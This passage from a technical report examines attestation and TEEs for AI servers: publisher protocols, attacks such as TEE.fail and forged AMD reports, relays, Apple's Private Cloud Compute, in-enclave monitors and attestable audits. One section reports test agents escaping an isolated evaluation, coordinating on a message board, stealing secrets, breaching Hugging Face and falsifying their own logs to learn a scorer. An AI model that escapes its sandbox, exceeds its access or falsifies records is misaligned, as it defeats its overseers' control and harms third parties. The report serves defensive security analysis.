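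Someone might alter the attestation results in these records, hold them back or replay old ones as they travel from the protected machine to the organisation that relies on them. In MITRE's draft, a component called the publisher sends the results. It signs each message, which contains the machine's identity, its status, the time and a number that rises by one with every message.

Suppose the latest message is number 1042 and reports a FAIL. If an attacker resends number 1038, a PASS, the receiver rejects it because it accepts only numbers higher than the last one it saw. This rule doesn't require the receiver to investigate missing numbers, but it should do so. Otherwise, the attacker could block number 1042 and let through number 1043, a PASS produced while the intruder had the machine restored.

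After a reboot, the numbering restarts, so the receiver has to stop trusting the machine until it gets a full new attestation. A receiver that asks for the current status can include a nonce, which the publisher signs with its reply.

If the machine sends nothing, the draft counts that as a FAIL, and if the publisher stops publishing, the receiver treats the machine as untrusted. Spina and colleagues also want any FAIL to immediately cancel the machine's unexpired compliance certificates.

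A compromised publisher is a harder problem because it might keep sending PASS messages after the appraiser, which judges the evidence, has reported a FAIL. It cannot forge the hardware's signature on the underlying evidence, and the rule about silence stops it from sending nothing. The draft also calls for the results to go into a public, append-only log, and argues that any difference between the log and the publisher's messages proves "publicly and irrefutably" that the publisher lied. That is true only if the results reach the log without going through the publisher, since a publisher that supplied both could leave the same FAIL out of each. Someone also has to compare the log with the messages regularly.

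### Binding an agent's record to the hardware

An agent's log usually comes from the same software whose trustworthiness is in question. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. The paper's design combines logging with attestation. For each action, the agent's software writes a signed record of what the agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. It then hashes the outcome and passes the hash, with a fresh nonce from the verifier, to the machine's TPM. The TPM includes both in a signed quote of its registers, one of which holds a measurement of the model.

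The verifier judges each action and the platform it ran on separately. It marks the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, depending on the agent's record. It marks the platform as attested if the registers match the reference values, contested if they don't, and expired if the evidence is too old. An authorised action on a contested platform deserves the most attention, because the agent's record supports the action but the machine was not the one the operator described.

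Nobody has yet tried the design on real hardware. Sokolov ran it once on a single computer, with a software emulator in place of a TPM, an invented agent record, and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash. The verifier accepted the genuine case and marked the platform as contested after the model's hash value changed. It also rejected a replayed quote and a forged outcome. This shows the protocol works as intended, but provides no evidence about its speed or its security on a physical machine.

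The binding prevents anyone from swapping the record for another later, but it does not make the record true, because the TPM signs whatever hash the software gives it. Sokolov is therefore too optimistic in claiming that a reviewer need not take the operator's word "for any link in the chain". The operator's software still supplies the account of who authorised an action, and the TPM quote supports that account only as far as the registers show that the software was the approved version and nobody has altered it since.

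Requesting a hardware signature for every action could also be slow. Each signature took about 98 milliseconds in the guardrail experiment, so a machine signing one at a time could produce only about ten a second. A busier server could instead request one signature each second on the root of a Merkle tree that covers all the records since the previous signature.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The incident is an unusually well-documented test of whether monitoring and logs can reveal what agents do, although these agents were not serving customers. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes three alerts.

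| Alert | What responders found | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity by agents taking ExploitGym | To let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal package server | To rebuild the server, then resume testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to ExploitGym | To stop the test |

OpenAI staff who investigated on 27 June discovered that agents were leaving each other messages on the package server. OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the existence and significance of these messages. The company had the relevant facts, but apparently nobody connected the first incident with the second. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI agrees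 that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and first extracted data from a Hugging Face production server on 11 July. The alert came eight days later, on 19 July, and concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's storage services.

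Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model sorts the company's security telemetry, and correlating several signals revealed the attack. The company does not say how many false alarms this system produces. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, and completed in hours a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands in the logs, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

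*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account by the company, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour over four and a half days. Investigators recovered the actions from logs in a sandbox that the agents had used and matched them with the platform's own logs.

These logs showed which systems and credentials the attacker had reached, but not who the attacker was. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know which model had powered the agents. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account. The two companies'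 logs had no shared trace identifier, so the companies had to use these details to match them.

The logs were also a poor guide to motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the agents' written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

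Even with this much material, METR had to estimate when individual actions happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent's run. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how complete the transcripts were, METR staff picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and later found that the agents had made errors, including overlooking a large amount of data.

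In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified entries, so the recorded command differed from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that false entries at the source are a practical problem. A Merkle tree built from these transcripts would have preserved the false commands along with the genuine ones.

METR considers it unlikely that agents altered or deleted messages on the board before OpenAI copied them, but cannot rule it out, because by 19 July agents had administrator access to the system that stored the messages. If OpenAI had saved a Merkle root outside that system on 13 July, a consistency proof would have shown whether anyone had later changed the messages posted before then.

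OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after it knew what to look for, and an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The change in procedure may matter more. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the test continued.

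Attestation of approved software would not by itself have flagged the attack. OpenAI had chosen the models and started the test itself, so the models' measurements would have matched the reference values while the agents were breaking out. At Hugging Face, the container images and published packages proved clean, and an intruder using valid credentials does not change their hashes. Runtime measurement might have caught one stage, when agents installed their own plug-ins on OpenAI's package server between 26 June and 4 July. Checking that server's files against an approved list could have revealed the plug-ins before 5 July, if the policy covered scripts as well as compiled programs.

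## How can attestation fail or be defeated?

During the attack on Hugging Face, attestation would have given correct results without revealing the attack. It can also give wrong results, leading a verifier to accept an altered or unprotected machine. A trustworthy result depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware's signing key stays secret | An attacker extracts the key and signs false reports | TEE.fail, on Intel processors |
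| The processor shields the memory | An attacker reads or changes protected data while the reports stay genuine | Battering RAM |
| The evidence comes from the machine at the other end | An attacker presents another machine's report | A flaw in the software Cocos AI |
| The reference values are right | The approved list includes bad software, or the measurement leaves something out | Unmeasured start-up tables |
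| The measured software has no exploitable flaw | An attacker takes over approved software | A memory error in an inference server |

### Physical attacks on memory

A TEE encrypts its data before sending it to the server's memory chips, which sit outside the processor. On current server processors, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who taps the connection to the memory chips can't decrypt the data directly, but can spot repeated ciphertexts and use them to work out secrets. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that Intel's earlier design for personal computers protected memory better but covered only 512 megabytes, and that the weaker encryption allowed Intel to cover up to a terabyte. A model server needs the larger capacity because the model's weights alone can exceed 100 gigabytes.

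Researchers published four inexpensive physical attacks on this kind of memory in 2024 and 2025. SecurityWeek puts the equipment cost at $10 for BadRAM and $50 for Battering RAM. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
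| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | $50 | Protected data, and on SGX the power to change them | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and secrets inside AMD virtual machines | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

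BadRAM made two memory addresses point to the same memory location, so the host could reach protected data through the second address. The manufacturers' fixes check for such duplicates at start-up. Battering RAM uses a small circuit board that behaves normally during this check and misdirects the processor afterwards. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop both attacks, maintenance staff or a government could install the board, and the attack would leave no trace.

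TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Earlier work had estimated that tapping server memory cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They extracted an Intel key from a machine whose security status was "UpToDate" and could use the key to sign attestation reports for software that was not running in a TEE.

The attack also undermined GPU attestation, without breaking NVIDIA's GPU. The team paired their forged CPU evidence with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, and a language-model application passed both checks while running without protection. Normally, measured software in the virtual machine requests the report from its own GPU. When the CPU report is forged, that software isn't there to do so. The shared nonce that Spina and colleagues require doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it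 to a GPU elsewhere.

The AMD result is narrower. On a recent processor with extra protection against earlier attacks, the team extracted signing keys from ordinary encryption software running inside a protected virtual machine. An attacker could similarly try to extract any keys a model server keeps in such a machine.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation because AMD considers physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. In its reply to the earlier Battering RAM and WireTap attacks, Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer processors. This mode can help against Battering RAM, which redirects data, but Intel does not claim that it stops attackers who only observe memory traffic, as in WireTap and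 TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang's team that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

### Attacks through software

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) shows that control of a server's host software is enough to forge attestation reports on one generation of AMD processors. An operator's employee may have that control even if they cannot open the server.

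AMD gives each firmware version a different signing key, so that a flaw in old firmware does not endanger reports about newer versions. The processor starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly:

secret for version v − 1 = hash(secret for version v)

Firmware version 7 receives the secret for version 7. It can compute the secrets for version 6 and below, but it cannot reverse the hash to get the secret for version 8. If attackers break version 7, customers can protect themselves by requiring version 8. But anyone who has the root secret can compute all the others and forge a report for any version.

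Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand an attacker with both. Shen and Qin did not test GPU attestation, but a forged AMD report would break the link between CPU and GPU just as a forged Intel one does.

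AMD published a security brief about the first stage of the attack, but replied that the extraction of the secret needed no action because it depends on that first stage, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. This reasoning is unconvincing because the vulnerable start-up code is a permanent part of the chip, so a dishonest operator can reinstall old firmware and exploit it. AMD introduced version-specific keys to protect customers against operators who reinstall old firmware. However, the published attack applies only to Milan processors, and a customer can avoid it by refusing reports from them.

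Other recent attacks have been easier to deal with. Shen and Qin describe Fabricked, which bypasses SEV-SNP by changing how the processor routes data during start-up, and StackWarp, which can corrupt data or redirect programs inside a protected virtual machine. AMD released updates with higher version numbers, so a verifier can reject machines that lack them. This works only if the verifier enforces it, and the *OpenPcc* client accepts Intel processors marked "OutOfDate".

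In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from side effects, such as how a program uses the processor's cache. This doesn't require altering the software or stealing a signing key, so attestation reports remain valid. *TDXRay* (2026) describes such an attack on Intel TDX, which a malicious cloud operator can carry out using only the host's software. The researchers notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025 because these companies publicly rely on confidential computing for private use of AI models.

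### Reports from the wrong machine

A dishonest machine can pass off an honest machine's report as its own. The usual defense is an attested channel, but its strength depends on what the evidence covers. Cocos AI, a system for running AI in TEEs, bound its evidence to the temporary key used to set up a connection rather than to the connection itself. According to the vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker who extracted this key could relay or divert the session, and the customer's software would accept it. The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors.

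The researchers who found the flaw think the problem is more general. In a draft published by the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, they argue that evidence exchanged during connection set-up may not be enough to protect later traffic. An alternative is to attest after set-up, when the evidence can cover the established connection.

An August version of the IETF draft compares severity ratings. The relay flaw scores 7.5 out of 10, Fabricked 5.9 and BadRAM 5.3, while TEE.fail and WireTap have no rating. The researchers conclude that attested connections are among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison does not establish this, since TEE.fail and WireTap, both physical attacks, are unrated only because they have no official vulnerability record. Intel declined to create one for WireTap.

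Customers are unlikely to notice a relay. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads each request and then forwards it to the real service, so the answers look normal. The paper's system, TLSLatch, attests that the server's temporary key for the connection originated inside the protected virtual machine. It holds back outgoing traffic until this check succeeds and requires no changes to the application.

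Even a perfectly bound channel may lead to a genuine TEE in a machine that an attacker physically controls. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation identifies the code that is running but not where it runs. This gap became serious after TEE.fail, and several systems now try to show who owns a machine or where it is.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simple method based on the unique identifier in each processor:

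1. The organisation that manages the machine reads the identifier from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. The customer's software carries out normal attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate.

A report from another machine fails the last check because it contains a different identifier. It fails even if the attacker has stolen that machine's signing key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. Sakurai compares the method with several others, including the four listed below it in this table.

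| System | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages it | Customers must trust that organisation's physical security |
| AMD's VLEK keys | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD only, and apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Intel only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance, by Rezabek and colleagues | The cloud company, through a TPM | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for each TPM quote |
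| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Expensive inspections and a shared registry |

None of these measures a machine's location directly. An organisation's certificate shows that the organisation once registered the processor. The certificate remains valid until the organisation revokes it, even if someone steals or secretly sells the machine.

Sakurai also assumes that flaws in the processor's trusted code either show up in attestation or are still unknown. Milan is a counterexample because the attack is public and the forged report can show any firmware version. If a cloud administrator extracts the secret from a registered Milan machine, the forged reports will contain the correct identifier, and the check will pass.

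Sakurai also argues that knowing the owner helps against relays, because an attacker would need physical access to extract the connection's key. This argument does not account for key leaks through bugs in the server's software. Such bugs are a realistic risk for a large inference server that processes input from strangers, so proof of ownership should supplement a well-bound channel rather than replace it.

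### Wrong reference values and flawed software

A genuine measurement can leave out something that matters. Shen and Qin cite an attack by Takekoshi and colleagues on the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain code. The start-up measurement does not cover these tables, so a malicious host could use them to run its own code in the virtual machine's kernel while every measurement still matched its reference value.

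The reference values can also be wrong. Spina and colleagues consider an employee with permission to deploy software who installs a malicious kernel and approves its hash. In their framework, the platform vendor sets the reference values for the kernel and monitoring tools, and customers cannot override them. This stops the employee but leaves customers dependent on the vendor to withdraw a bad kernel.

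MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) assumes that nobody has stolen the keys that sign new software builds. An attacker with such a key could sign a malicious inference server, and a verifier that accepts any correctly signed build would approve it.

Correctly approved software may still have exploitable flaws. One of MITRE's examples is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Runtime checks may detect what an intruder does next, but they do not remove the bug, and an intruder may act between checks. A malicious host can also exploit flaws in the guest's kernel. In Heckler and WeSee, two attacks from 2024 that Shen and Qin cite, the host did this by sending false interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and handle an event). Similarly, an attested guardrail can run exactly as published and still let harmful content through.

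### Dependence on manufacturers and their services

A customer who checks attestation evidence also trusts everyone who helped issue or verify it. Spina and colleagues distinguish three types of trust anchor and want operators to disclose which type they use for each piece of evidence.

| Type | How the customer verifies the evidence | Whom the customer trusts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: silicon-rooted | Through certificates that lead directly to the manufacturer's root key | The manufacturer's keys | An AMD report that the customer checks |
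| B: provider-mediated | Through a cloud company's service or credential | The manufacturer's keys and the cloud company | Microsoft Azure Attestation |
| C: vendor-service-mediated | Through a service that the manufacturer runs | The manufacturer's keys and its service | Intel's verification service in *OpenPcc* |

One server can combine types, such as type A for its CPU and type C for its GPU. Spina and colleagues do not rank the types, because a customer who already trusts the cloud company loses little by using its service. Type B is a poor choice for a customer who wants protection from that company, since the company would be judging evidence about its own machines.

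MITRE's threat model includes a compromised or coerced verification service, which could approve evidence it should reject, issue a token for the wrong machine, or refuse to issue one. MITRE correctly says that accepting only type A evidence excludes this adversary "by construction", but the manufacturer behind the service remains a risk. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either each TEE's signing key or the secret from which the key derives. A dishonest or coerced manufacturer could therefore forge type A evidence too.

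The damage from a leaked key depends on which key it is. If attackers obtain the key for one firmware version, the manufacturer can release a new version with a new key. A root secret like Milan's is fixed in the chip, so if it leaks, verifiers have to stop trusting that chip altogether. If a manufacturer's certificate-signing key leaked, attackers could certify fake processors, and every report that relied on that key would be in doubt.

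Verifiers can stop accepting a stolen key once it is revoked, but revocation takes time. Suppose an attacker extracts a key, the theft is discovered 30 days later, the manufacturer publishes the revocation 7 days after that, and the customer's software downloads the revocation list once a week. The customer could then accept forged reports for up to 44 days. Sakurai's method lets the machine's owner revoke its own certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, which could remove most of the manufacturer's 7-day delay. It doesn't shorten the 30 days before discovery, and a physical attack that leaves no trace might never be discovered.

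Outages can also make attestation fail, because MITRE's framework counts missing evidence as a FAIL. A verification service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a model server depends on two such services and their outages never overlap, it could lose its trusted status for about 86 minutes that month.

Short-lived tokens can cover brief interruptions, but they rely on older evidence. MITRE also suggests type A verification as a fallback. A customer who has saved the manufacturer's certificates can then check a new report without contacting the manufacturer, but may miss a recent revocation.

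### The dispute over physical access

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs a chip, who secures it, and who controls the data. Critics object that this separation fails if the company running the chip can open the server. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator, but manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security.

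Defenders of attestation reply that manufacturers always excluded physical attacks from their threat models. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" this exclusion. That is a fair defence of AMD's specification, but it doesn't help a provider that tells customers they don't have to trust the provider. The more useful defence, whose strength depends on the attacker, is that attestation still stops attackers without physical access and makes cheating more expensive and risky for those who have it.

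Attestation is most effective against a remote intruder, who cannot tap the memory and usually does not control the host. If he replaces measured software, the evidence changes. His best option is to exploit a flaw in approved software, which attestation does little to prevent.

TEEs are mainly designed to protect against a cloud administrator who controls the host but cannot enter the data centre. Against this adversary, the defenders' claim is only partly true. It fails on Milan, where an administrator can forge reports using software alone. On other hardware it depends on updates being installed promptly, and *TDXRay* shows that an administrator may be able to learn secrets from a machine whose attestation is sound. The evidence that a server runs the approved model is therefore stronger than the evidence that nobody can observe its users' prompts.

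The critics are largely right about attacks by the data centre's owner. The equipment for TEE.fail costs very little compared with a server full of GPUs, and one stolen key can sign reports for any number of machines. Cheating on a large scale could still leave evidence. If an owner used one key for 1,000 Intel servers, all 1,000 would appear to have the same processor, though customers would notice only if they compared identifiers across servers. To avoid this, the owner would have to extract 1,000 keys, which would take far more work and involve more people who might reveal the cheating.

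Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This argument is plausible when an AI company rents servers from a large cloud company that has no stake in deceiving the AI company's customers. It is much weaker when the AI company owns the data centre, because the company that might want to deceive customers then also has physical access to the machines. An ownership certificate would not help, since it would correctly name the AI company as the owner.

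A state may be able to compel the data-centre owner, the manufacturer and the verification service to cooperate. MITRE's threat model covers coerced services, but it assumes the manufacturers' hardware and signing keys are sound. Attestation therefore offers little assurance against a state with power over the manufacturer. A foreign state without that power has to break in remotely or recruit someone with access to the building. Requiring evidence from two independent sources, such as a processor manufacturer and a cloud company in different countries, would make coercion harder.

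A customer who only needs to know which model produced an answer can have someone repeat a sample of the calculations instead of relying on the chip. This works even if the operator has physical access to every server. But whoever repeats a calculation has to see the prompt, so this method cannot replace a TEE where prompts must stay private.

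## Who can see the evidence, and what does it let them check?

The people who depend on a model server see different parts of the evidence about it, so a user may be unable to run a check that is easy for the operator. Spina and colleagues describe four viewers in MITRE's draft: the cloud provider, a tenant that rents a protected virtual machine, the operator of the application inside it, and the end user. The table adds an outside auditor and a regulator, whose access depends on contracts and laws.

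| Viewer | What the viewer can see | What the viewer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Hardware reports and firmware versions of its own machines | Which machines to update or repair |
| Tenant | The full hardware report and a hash of the virtual machine's image | Whether to release keys to the machine |
| Operator | All evidence about its software, including kernel checks and the integrity of the weights | Whether to release keys, block traffic or raise an alarm |
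| User | A hardware report tied to the connection, and perhaps a summary of the machine's status | Whether to send data |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows, possibly including source code and internal records | Whether to endorse the operator's claims |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whether to order changes or impose penalties |

The draft gives each machine one overall verdict. The tenant and the operator receive the signed verdict, and the user may be able to request it over the attested connection. The cloud provider doesn't receive it, because a TEE should hide the workload from the hardware's owner. But the provider is best placed to examine the machine itself, and MITRE's threat model makes it responsible for protecting against physical tampering.

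Users see the least evidence. In the draft, they don't receive the hashes of the application's containers or the evidence about the weights. They can verify that a genuine TEE is at the other end of the connection, but they rely on the operator's summary to learn which model it runs. Spina and colleagues also expect most users to accept only evidence that leads directly to the chip maker's root key, because users did not choose the cloud company. This policy determines who vouches for the hardware but does not help users identify the model.

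For many services, even the hardware check is difficult. Operators commonly put a load balancer or web firewall in front of their servers, and it decrypts each request before passing it on. The user's connection ends at this intermediary, whose key doesn't match the one in the TEE's report. According to Spina and colleagues, this affects most real deployments. An operator can switch to a simpler load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it, or add a second layer of encryption between the user's software and the TEE, as *OpenPcc* does. Some companies already add this second layer, but there is no common standard for it.

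An auditor can examine more than a user can, but attestation covers only a small part of a typical security audit. For example, American defence contractors that handle certain government information must meet 110 security requirements. MITRE's *Annex A Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026) estimates that attestation provides relevant evidence for about 21 of them, although its table lists only 13. Attestation can't show whether staff have had security training, whether the company has a plan for incidents, or who can enter the building.

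For the requirements it does cover, MITRE proposes signed statements that a machine currently complies, each of which would expire after about one attestation interval. An auditor who collected them could check compliance throughout the year instead of only during a visit. The annex stresses that the statements are not a certification, and that assessors may interpret the requirements differently.

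### What a matching hash leaves open

Suppose an operator's server runs a program that copies every prompt to a file the operator's staff can read. If the operator approves this program, its hash becomes the reference value, and attestation will keep confirming that the approved program is running.

*Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) argues that attestation alone gives users enough evidence only if the hardware is correct and open to review, and users build and install all the software above the TEE themselves. Few customers of an AI service could do this. AMD, Intel and Arm have released source code for important parts of their TEE software, and Amazon has published the findings of an audit of its Nitro system. The paper describes these steps as useful but insufficient, because users also need a way to hold the people who write and review the code accountable.

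If the operator publishes its builds, outsiders can examine the program behind a hash. But the operator could still give researchers a clean build and run a different one for a single customer, with valid attestation for both. A transparency log makes this much riskier for the operator, provided that the customer's software refuses any build that is not in the log. The operator can still run a bad build, but has to list it publicly and can't remove the entry later without detection.

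### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In its 2024 announcement, quoted in *11th June 2024* (Willison, 2024), the company promised to publish the software image of every production build. It also said that users' devices would send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software.

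Apple's description of the process, reproduced on the website ComputerBase, amounts to the following:

1. Apple records the measurements of each release in a public transparency log.
2. A server provides its public key and attested measurements.
3. The user's device checks whether the measurements match a release in the log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the key to the request so that the server can open it.

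Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a release's software after the release enters the log, so a user may send data to a build that no outside researcher has been able to examine. If researchers later found a flaw, they could use the log to identify the release that contained it, but that release might already have processed three months of requests.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading the binaries and running a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can also modify and debug the software. Apple had to adapt the kernel and boot process for the virtual machine, and the tools use demonstration models. Researchers can use the tools to study how a server handles a request, but can learn little from them about how well Apple's production models answer it.

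Apple has released source code for only some components, including those that create and check attestations. For the rest, researchers must analyze the binaries, which takes longer and makes a well-hidden flaw easier to miss. To encourage them, Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that can run any code with any privileges, $250,000 for one that exposes a user's request data, and $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position in the network.

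The check also depends on Apple's software on the user's device. A faulty or malicious update could skip the comparison with the log. The released source code includes the program that makes this comparison, so researchers can at least see how it should work.

Apple also makes and certifies the server chips, so no independent manufacturer vouches for the hardware. An outside auditor can partly compensate for this. Apple (2026) published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's claims about its controls over the Private Cloud Compute Provisioning System from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor can examine internal procedures that software images don't show, but readers then have to trust the auditor's judgement.

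Outsiders can verify much less of Google's later service for private AI processing. *OpenPcc* reports that Google had published neither binaries nor source code. Attestation could still show whether the software had changed, but without a program to download and test, researchers could not check for themselves what it does with a prompt.

### Private prompts and hidden misuse

If a service hides prompts from its operator, the operator can't see that a user is asking for help with a cyberattack or that the model is returning nonsense. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when privacy rules kept its engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Apple filters the log messages that leave its servers because a message that helps an engineer find a fault might also contain part of a user's request.

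A possible solution is to put a monitor inside the TEE that reads the prompts and answers and releases only alerts or totals. Attestation shows users which monitor is running. MITRE's framework already releases only a signed verdict about the machine, but its sensors don't read prompts, which are much harder to summarise safely.

Totals work well for detecting faults that affect many users. During Anthropic's second fault, answers in English sometimes contained Thai words. A monitor could have counted these answers and released hourly totals for each type of server. A jump on the TPU servers alone would have pointed engineers to the fault without anyone reading a conversation.

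Even totals can reveal something about individuals. If only one customer uses a server overnight, the total for that night describes that customer. Differential privacy, a standard remedy, adds random noise to each total. If one customer can change the total by at most 1, the monitor can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which gives

standard deviation of the noise = √2 / ε

where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε at 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. An increase from 100 to 1,000 faulty answers would still be obvious, but an increase from 2 to 5 dangerous requests would disappear in the noise.

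To catch rare misuse, the monitor therefore has to send alerts about individual requests, and each alert reveals something about a prompt. An alert for instructions on making nerve agents is easy to justify, but an alert for the name of an opposition politician would be surveillance. Users need to read the rules to tell which kind the monitor applies. But publishing the rules, like publishing a guardrail, helps attackers find wording that gets through. An auditor could inspect the rules in confidence instead, but users would again have to trust the auditor.

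Someone also has to limit how many alerts the monitor can send. A yes-or-no alert carries at most one bit of information, but 20 yes-or-no answers about the same prompt could distinguish among 2^20 possibilities, or just over a million. A dishonest operator could therefore use a series of innocent-looking rules to work out what a user had written.

False alarms cause more trouble when nobody can read the prompt to check them. The earlier detector raised about 1,000 false alerts for 9 true ones, so an operator that automatically blocked every flagged request would mostly block harmless ones. If the monitor released flagged prompts for review instead, staff would read about 1,000 private prompts to find 9 attacks.

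Misuse spread over weeks is even harder to detect. A user might ask for dangerous instructions in small pieces that each look harmless. The monitor needs access to earlier requests to recognise the pattern, but private services usually promise to erase them.

A monitor inside the TEE is therefore a good way to detect widespread faults but only a partial solution to misuse. Much of the necessary technology exists, since Jin and colleagues have run an attested guardrail in a TEE. But they did not test whether such a system could report misuse to an operator while keeping ordinary prompts private.

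### Attestable Audits

A TEE can also keep secrets between a model's developer and its auditor. The developer may not want to hand over the weights, while the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test where neither side can see the other's material:

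1. A TEE starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation that contains its public key.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model and the test code from tampering with the rest of the system.
4. The TEE signs the result together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes this record in a transparency log.

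When the developer offers the model to users, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. This lets a user confirm that the audited model produced the answer, without seeing the model's weights or the test.

The team built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU (exam-style questions), a summarising task, and ToxicChat (a test for toxic answers). They used Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits to fit in the TEE's memory, and ran the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU for comparison.

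| Measure | 4-bit model in the TEE, on a CPU | 16-bit model on a GPU, without a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU. The TEE cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of a CPU without a TEE ($2.61) relative to the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU, since adding the TEE multiplied the CPU's cost by only 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a protected GPU to cost as little as five times as much as the ordinary GPU. That may be too pessimistic, since *OpenPcc* usually lost only a few percent of its speed.

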